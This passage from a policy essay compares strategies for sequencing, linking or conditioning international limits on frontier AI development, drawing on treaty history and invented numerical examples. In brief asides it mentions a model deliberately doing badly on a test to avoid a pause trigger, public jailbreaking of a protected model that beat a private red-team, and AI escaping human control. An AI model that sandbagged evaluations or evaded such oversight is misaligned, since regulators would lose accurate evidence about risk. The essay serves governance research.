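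The November principles suggest another route, a statute imposing the waiting period and the capability thresholds on every frontier company. The companies would then not need to agree on these limits with one another, which would remove most of the antitrust difficulty. But Congress would have to pass the statute, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that President Trump disagreed with the call for a slowdown. Amodei has also urged companies to set voluntary standards while lawmakers work, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

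The companies' agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed on 29 September. In the one-page document, the signatories say they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* contrasts this wording with enforceable agreements on foreign investment, which use "will" or "shall". In the accord, the companies use "will" only to promise regular meetings to establish standards.

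The accord is not legally binding and sets no limit on the pace of development. It has had some influence on the first step, because OpenAI cites it as one reason for admitting assessors. But it asks for less than Altman had promised two and a half weeks earlier, and OpenAI can now meet the accord's terms without keeping his promise.

### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded to the employees' letter in August 2026 with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but they would prepare for it now without slowing anything yet. The government would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes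 automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster.

Displacement, the shift of resources from a limited activity to other work, weakens most of the limits in earlier proposals, but it is the purpose of Amodei's plan. In the hypothetical example of a halved training budget, the developer regained more than half of the lost capability by moving the freed money into research and inference. It would regain none if all that money went to safety work and wider use instead, and neither raised capability.

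That condition will not hold perfectly. Wider use brings in revenue, which can pay for the next training run, and safety research sometimes makes models more capable. The incentives would also have to be large, because a company that believed automated research could put it permanently ahead would not give it up for a modest subsidy.

Many of Fist and colleagues' recommendations concern information, as does Amodei's first step. They want companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, but would legally require them to disclose only information about managing risk. They discuss the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July that would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. They also recommend work on technology for verifying agreements between parties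 that do not trust each other.

The two plans differ mainly in when a restriction begins. Amodei's waiting period would apply to every much more capable model once the law passed, while the Institute for Progress's restriction would begin only after evidence of severe risk. The second approach would cause less unnecessary delay if automated research proves harmless or slow. But it relies on officials recognising the threshold in time, and METR's estimate for one company took 11 weeks of privileged access and still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

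### Objections that the plan is too weak or favours leading firms

Some critics want a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

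Mowshowitz finds the last two reasons unconvincing because Amodei asserts them with little argument, and would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. He also doubts that required risk reports and audits would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. The power to block training or internal use addresses this problem better, since a regulator could use it to stop a dangerous project, but its strength would depend on thresholds that nobody has yet proposed.

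Another complaint is that the rules would protect the companies that help write them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require and could shut out newcomers. He also thinks Amodei says too little about how to control the regulators. Scientific American reported similar suspicions about an earlier Anthropic call for a pause, which came just after the company filed for a stock market listing.

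Amodei partly addresses this by exempting smaller companies and by refusing to let compliance shield a company from lawsuits. The waiting period would also most burden whichever company had the strongest new model. Anthropic has already accepted some disadvantage by delaying for six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

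These points make the plan look less like a way to protect Anthropic, but they leave open who should choose the thresholds and evaluators. The companies currently choose their own evaluators. A start-up that reached the frontier would also lose its exemption just when compliance costs would probably hurt it most.

### China and the third step

The strength of the objection about China depends on how long a slowdown lasts. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay or a 90-day wait would fit within that lead, but the extra year or two he hoped for in September would not, unless China slowed down too.

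His answer is to slow China through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models. Holding back American releases might also slow Chinese developers, because they would have fewer models to distil.

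However, tighter chip controls could make a treaty harder to reach, because they push China towards making its own chips and give it little reason to trust an American proposal to slow down together. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking cooperation, so he would be asking China to accept limits without offering it the chips it has been denied.

After President Xi's visit in September, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". When Amodei praised the channel in his November essay, he was still referring to the September announcement. Such a channel could warn one country about an accident in the other, but it does not give either country inspectors or restrict what their companies may train.

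## Fixed order, joint introduction or conditions: the arguments compared

Each treaty, policy and proposal limited one part of a competition and left another part open.

| Case | Limited first | Left open | Where effort moved or may move | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Number of cruisers | 10,000-ton cruisers | Observed, though navies already wanted cruisers |
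| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Underground tests | Observed |
| SALT, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences, together | Warheads per missile | More warheads | Observed |
| US chip export controls | Chips sold to China | Research, rented computing | Efficient training, foreign data centres, smuggling | Observed, amounts uncertain |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training, chips and research, together | Existing models, small clusters | Hidden research | Predicted |
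| Miotti's and Aguirre's plans | Size of training runs, with a speed limit at once or later | Better methods | Efficient methods, scattered sites | Predicted |
| Hardwired pause | Chips that can train models | Inference, research | Longer inference, methods saved for later | Predicted |
| OpenAI's perplexity proposal | Pretraining progress | Post-training, inference | Post-training, inference | Predicted; a similar shift happened without a limit |
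| Company frameworks, 2026 | Release and some training | Most internal use | Internal research | Continued use observed, shift of effort presumed |
| Amodei's plan | Nothing at first, then self-improvement | Safety work, wider use | Safety work, wider use (intended) | Predicted |

In the four cases with the best evidence, effort went into whatever the limit did not restrict. But people tend to study limits that went wrong, so the table may overstate how regularly this displacement happens. The table's only tested example of limits introduced together is SALT, which did not limit warheads.

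### The argument for a fixed order

Supporters of a fixed order argue that inspectors can already check some limits but not others, that a partial limit is better than none, and that early steps build the trust needed for later ones.

Inspectors can check some limits more easily than others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and ranks four ways of verifying an agreement, from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, remote sensing, inspections, and monitoring built into hardware. All four mainly help to find chips or see what the chips are doing. A government that followed this ranking would limit hardware first and research much later.

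The objection is that the easiest thing to count may not be the most dangerous. The superpowers, for example, limited missile launchers but then put more warheads on their missiles. A supporter of a fixed order can reply that governments may tighten a proxy once it stops working, but this requires that a better measure still be available by then. A ban on flight tests of missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) would have been far easier to check before the tests were finished than after. The order of limits therefore shouldn't depend only on what inspectors can check today.

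A partial limit is better than none in the simplest case. In the invented example of a halved training budget, the developer moved all the freed money elsewhere and still lost 13% of its capability. But a partial limit can do harm if it pushes effort into something harder to control. *The Closing Window* rates progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of chips as only difficult to reverse. A training cap that moved money into research could therefore slow development for a few years but leave governments with a worse problem afterwards.

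A partial limit can also relieve the public pressure that would have produced a fuller one, as the 1963 test ban arguably did. The best reply is that the fuller limit was probably never on offer. Governments have to judge this case by case, because refusing a partial limit makes sense only if they have a reasonable chance of getting a fuller one.

Whether early steps build trust is less certain. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations*, an article on social exchange theory, points out that whoever moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation, and so must already trust the other party. If the United States opened its data centres to inspection this year in return for China doing the same next year, China could collect the information and then refuse.

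Small steps reduce that risk. If each country divides a concession worth 100 into ten equal parts and they take turns, neither ever has more than 10 at stake. This works for a list of data centres, because a country can disclose a few entries at a time, but it works badly for a trade secret, where a single disclosure may give away most of the value.

Trust may also matter less than supporters of gradual steps assume. *The Closing Window* cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. That mistrust is why inspections were useful to them. This weakens the case for waiting until relations improve, but early steps would still give inspectors the time they need to learn the work and build their equipment.

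### Measures that may not be available later

Another way to choose an order is to start with the limits that governments are about to lose the ability to impose. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways they could lose the option of restraining AI. It rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last group includes developing a catastrophically dangerous model, even if the developer never releases it.

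Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Before a model is trained, governments have to watch some very large sites, but afterwards they might have to watch almost every small one.

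A less valuable measure can be worth introducing first. Suppose a government can introduce only one measure a year. Measure A prevents harm worth 10 each year and will always be available. Measure B prevents harm worth 6 each year, but only if it starts now.

| Order | Benefit of A over five years | Benefit of B over five years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A this year, B no longer possible | 50 | 0 | 50 |
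| B this year, A next year | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Starting with B gives the better result even though A is worth more. Starting with A would be right only if a year without A meant losing more than the 30 that B provides, for example because A would prevent an imminent disaster.

Most of the recommendations in *The Closing Window* protect options that would be hard to recover, though the paper does not rank them in this way. Governments would locate existing chips, require new chips to report their location, and discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead. They would also keep chip manufacturing concentrated, pay for better monitoring technology, require developers to report capabilities, and share information with rival governments, but none of these measures would stop a training run.

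That is a weakness by the paper's own ratings, because chip tracking does not prevent better methods, new kinds of AI or dangerous models, the developments it considers almost impossible to reverse. Barnett answers that the measures are cheap and that governments could not enforce a later halt without them. He also thinks nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so waiting for a clear signal may mean acting too late. This is a good argument for tracking chips now, but it is equally good for an early limit on training, which would cost far more and which the paper does not yet ask governments to adopt.

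The recommendations can also conflict with each other. Export controls on chipmaking equipment keep chip production concentrated in the short run, but they could make the diplomacy harder, as could the controls on chips.

### The argument for joint introduction

The first argument for introducing limits together is that if developers can replace training with research, and research with inference, a government that limits only one of these encourages growth in the others.

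Critics usually object, fairly, that the substitutes are imperfect and that a limit on everything would be impossible to negotiate. A package need not cover everything, but it should cover the closest substitutes, because a single large gap can cancel much of its effect. In the invented budget example, adding a research freeze to the halving of training lowered capability by less than four further percentage points, because the developer could still spend more on inference.

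A package also lets countries with different strengths trade concessions, which political scientists and economists call *issue linkage*. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett (International Organization, 1979) observed that in most well-known attempts at linkage, powerful countries were trying to extend their leverage from one subject to another. They used the economic theory of exchange to describe a more cooperative kind, in which linking subjects allows agreements that benefit all parties.

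In this example, one state is ahead in computing power and the other in research. The invented numbers below show how much each state would gain or lose compared with having no agreement.

| Agreement | State ahead in computing power | State ahead in research |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit alone | −1 | +3 |
| Research limit alone | +3 | −1 |
| Both limits | +2 | +2 |

Each state would reject the limit that restricts what it does best, so separate negotiations would produce no agreement, but both would accept the package. The state that gains 3 could instead pay the other slightly more than 1 to accept a single limit. However, governments rarely give rivals money in return for restraint, and a concession on another limit may be easier to defend at home.

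The example assumes that the effects of the two limits add up. If research and computing power substitute for each other, each limit is worth more when the other is in place, and both states could get more than +2 from the package. If one of the limits is easy to evade, the state that benefits from it could get much less than +3 and might be better off with no agreement.

Adding an issue can also ruin a negotiation. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) showed that adding or removing issues can create, shrink or destroy a *zone of possible agreement*, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Suppose that inspections of data centres would benefit each of two states by 1. If negotiators add a limit on military AI worth +2 to the first state and −3 to the second, the package is worth +3 to the first and −2 to the second. The second state refuses, and both lose the inspections,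 which they would have accepted on their own.

Removing an issue can save an agreement for the same reason. In 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the test ban and agreed on the treaty's text within two weeks.

The more limits a package contains, the more likely it is to fail. Suppose that a treaty has five limits and that negotiators have an 80% chance of settling each one, independently of the others. If they negotiated each limit separately, they would settle four on average. If nothing takes effect until all five are settled, the chance of any agreement is only 33% (0.8^5). Linkage is meant to improve these odds by letting negotiators trade concessions, but a dispute over one limit that no concession elsewhere could resolve would still hold up the other four.

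The same problem continues after the treaty is in force. When one violation puts every limit at risk, governments have a stronger reason to comply, but they also have more to lose from a false accusation or a minor dispute. A treaty could reduce this risk by pairing obligations, so that if one party failed to admit inspectors to chip sites, the other would be released from its compute cap but not from its rules on releasing models.

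### Keeping countries in the agreement

Linkage can also discourage countries from leaving an agreement while still benefiting from it. In *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori distinguish a public good, which benefits outsiders too, from a club good, which members can keep to themselves. Slower AI development would be a public good if it made everyone safer, while access to advanced chips or a shared research centre could be a club good.

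Suppose a country gets 8 from staying in a safety agreement and 10 from leaving, because the other members' restraint would still protect it. It will leave. Now suppose members also share research worth 3 to each of them. Staying is then worth 11, so the country will stay unless more than a third of the research's value leaks to outsiders, which would make leaving worth more than 11.

Chips are a better inducement than published training methods because anyone can copy the methods. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others that relies on trade instead. An international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

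Carraro and Marchiori also explain why countries might decline to link two subjects even when linkage would bring more of them into an environmental agreement. A country that values joint research but dislikes the environmental limit might stay out of both, leaving fewer members to share the research. They cite other economists' related finding that agreements on many subjects may attract few countries. An AI treaty that restricts chips, research, training and release could easily attract few members, which matters if an outsider can build a frontier model.

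In their own model, countries must unanimously agree to link two subjects before negotiating on either, and each agrees only if its worst outcome with linkage is better than its best outcome without it. Real governments are less cautious than this, but they still have to agree on what belongs in a package before they can trade anything within it.

Supporters also claim that a joint start protects each side from having to go first. This is correct on paper, but the limits would take effect at different times, because a government can stop a training run in a day, whereas replacing the world's training chips would take years. Negotiators could tie each stage of one limit to a stage of the other. They would also have to write down what happens when a stage is late, since the United States never acted on its warning that it might leave the ABM Treaty if no fuller agreement followed.

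### The argument for conditions

Others would wait for evidence of danger before restricting anything. They argue that limits have real drawbacks, that tests can show when the danger is close, and that governments will find it easier to promise action in advance than to agree on it in an emergency.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a treaty of this kind in an essay for TIME after the 2024 American election. Signatories of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once public AI safety institutes decided that AI had come "too close to loss of control". The essay builds on a proposal in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for "if-then commitments", which take effect when a model shows a specified dangerous ability.

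The version by Scholefield and colleagues has two triggers. When a training run passed a compute threshold, the developer would have to accept audits of its model, security and risk management. Public institutes would also examine the model at intervals during development, and if they judged that it posed an unacceptable risk, the government would have to ensure that development paused. Some other proposals would allow an international laboratory to continue, but this one makes no such exemption.

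Only the first of these triggers is a number, and the paper leaves the institutes to set its value. Earlier proposals that it reviews start oversight at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Because the pause depends on a judgement, the treaty is harder to evade by training a model to do badly on one test, but easier to dispute.

The wording also leaves a gap. The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies if they determine that it does. With present tests, the institutes will often be unable to establish either. The UK's institute has stated that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work the paper discusses, adds that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology is much easier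 than making a weapon.

So the treaty needs a rule for uncertain cases. Most uncertain models will go ahead if development may continue until someone proves danger, but nearly all will stop if the developer must first prove safety. The TIME essay takes the stricter approach for the more general models, whose developers would have to show that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% (one in 50,000) a year. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 150,000 years of accident-free operation, added up across all copies of the model. The developer would therefore have to rely on theoretical arguments, which nobody can yet make convincingly.

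### A late measure or a wrong one

A limit that depends on a test result can take effect too late. Suppose that institutes test a model every three months, need a month to interpret the results, and wait two months for governments to act. A model could cross the trigger level just after one test, and the limit would begin about six months later. If the relevant ability doubled every four months, it would by then be 2.8 times the trigger level. To stop development at the dangerous level, governments would have to set the trigger at about 35% of that level. If faster AI research cut the doubling time to two months, the trigger would have to be 12.5%.

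A lower trigger catches more harmless models. Imagine that one model in 20 is dangerous, that a test identifies 90% of the dangerous models, and that it wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only about a third of the 140 flagged models would be dangerous, and five dangerous models would pass the test. After a few expensive false alarms, governments might ignore the test or demand a higher threshold.

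A government can end a mistaken pause after further tests and some months' delay, but it cannot be sure of removing a dangerous model that already exists. This difference supports a cautious trigger and a less disruptive response to the first warning. More frequent tests and tighter security would be easier to accept on weak evidence than a complete halt.

Scholefield and colleagues would use compute to decide which models to audit, which partly protects against a missed warning. That protection weakens as training methods improve, so they would let the institutes revise the compute threshold and add other measures. Researchers they cite suggest revising it as often as every couple of months.

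The promise to act is also doubtful. The first model to reach a trigger will probably belong to the leading country, which would then have the most to lose by stopping. Its promise is easier to get earlier, while several competitors think they might take the lead, but it can still argue that the test was faulty once its model reaches the trigger. Anthropic's retreat from its unconditional commitment shows that a developer may reconsider a promise well before the event meant to bring it into force.

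Scholefield and colleagues accept that the public and politicians may respond only after someone has been harmed. They therefore recommend starting with incident reports, security audits and checks on cloud customers, none of which has to wait for a treaty. A trigger is of little use if the means of enforcement do not exist when it is met. If inspectors need two years to locate enough chips and a trigger gives six months' warning, a chip register has to be in place before the warning comes.

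### What the arguments imply for research

The approaches differ most on when to limit research. Someone who starts with what inspectors can check would leave research until last, while someone most worried about displacement would restrict it at the same time as training.

Waiting for a condition to be met before restricting AI research works poorly. The obvious trigger would be a model that can automate AI research, but *The Closing Window* notes that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once such a model existed. According to the paper, some research restrictions would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

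Acting early would be costly and hard to enforce, for the same reasons as the MIRI treaty. As a more modest first step, governments could adopt only that treaty's interviews and employment checks for leading researchers, without forbidding any work. This would intrude on researchers' privacy and would not slow anything. But it would give inspectors some experience before a restriction began, and make it easier to notice a secret programme that hired many of those researchers.

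### The order of lifting limits

Governments will also have to decide when to relax a limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the terms of comparable treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of the treaties set out a test for deciding that the whole agreement had served its purpose, and they mainly described how a country could leave.

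Finke imagines a limit on training compute that signatories raise in steps. He calls the requirement for each increase a *relaxation condition* and grades the options against four standards. *Accuracy* means that the condition is met only when the risk really has fallen. *Verifiability* means that everyone can tell whether it has been met. The other two are how much freedom it leaves each country and whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully. These are six of the options he grades:

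| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
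| A condition to be agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No option scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. A date is easy to check but does not measure risk, and developers who expect the limit to end will spend the time preparing for a large run. An absence of incidents seems more informative, but a group that wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident. This condition would also need a severity threshold, since a database that Finke cites recorded 370 incidents in 2025.

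Progress in safety research comes closest to what governments care about, but tests of it can mislead. In an example from Finke, people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had used the private test as its condition would have relaxed the limit too soon.

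He proposes postponing the choice. The restrictions would begin immediately and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the restrictions by two years or end them. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also left the hard details for later, but it imposed no binding cuts in the meantime.

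The default matters a great deal in such a plan. As Finke describes it, the agreement seems to lapse if the parties cannot agree on conditions or on an extension, so a country that wants to resume only has to refuse both. If the limit continued by default, the most cautious country could keep it in place by refusing to agree. A compromise would be to let the limit rise by a small, fixed amount whenever the parties failed to agree.

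The limit could also weaken over five years as training methods become more efficient. If their efficiency tripled each year, a fixed cap would allow 243 times (3^5) as much effective compute at the end as at the beginning. The organisation might then have to recommend a lower cap before it could consider a higher one.

Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. He has in mind an outsider that acquires enough chips to catch up, and the notice period is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Without such an outsider he would omit the clause, because countries can disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate. Many governments still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

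He considers only one limit, so he does not say in what order governments should lift several. One guide is how easily they could reverse each step. They could widen access to an approved online model early, because its developer can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Larger training runs should come later and in small steps, since a finished model may be impossible to remove. Permission to publish new training methods or the weights of powerful models should come later still, because nobody can take back what thousands of people have copied. Monitoring should continue after all of these limits are lifted, because without it governments could not reliably restore one they had lifted by mistake.
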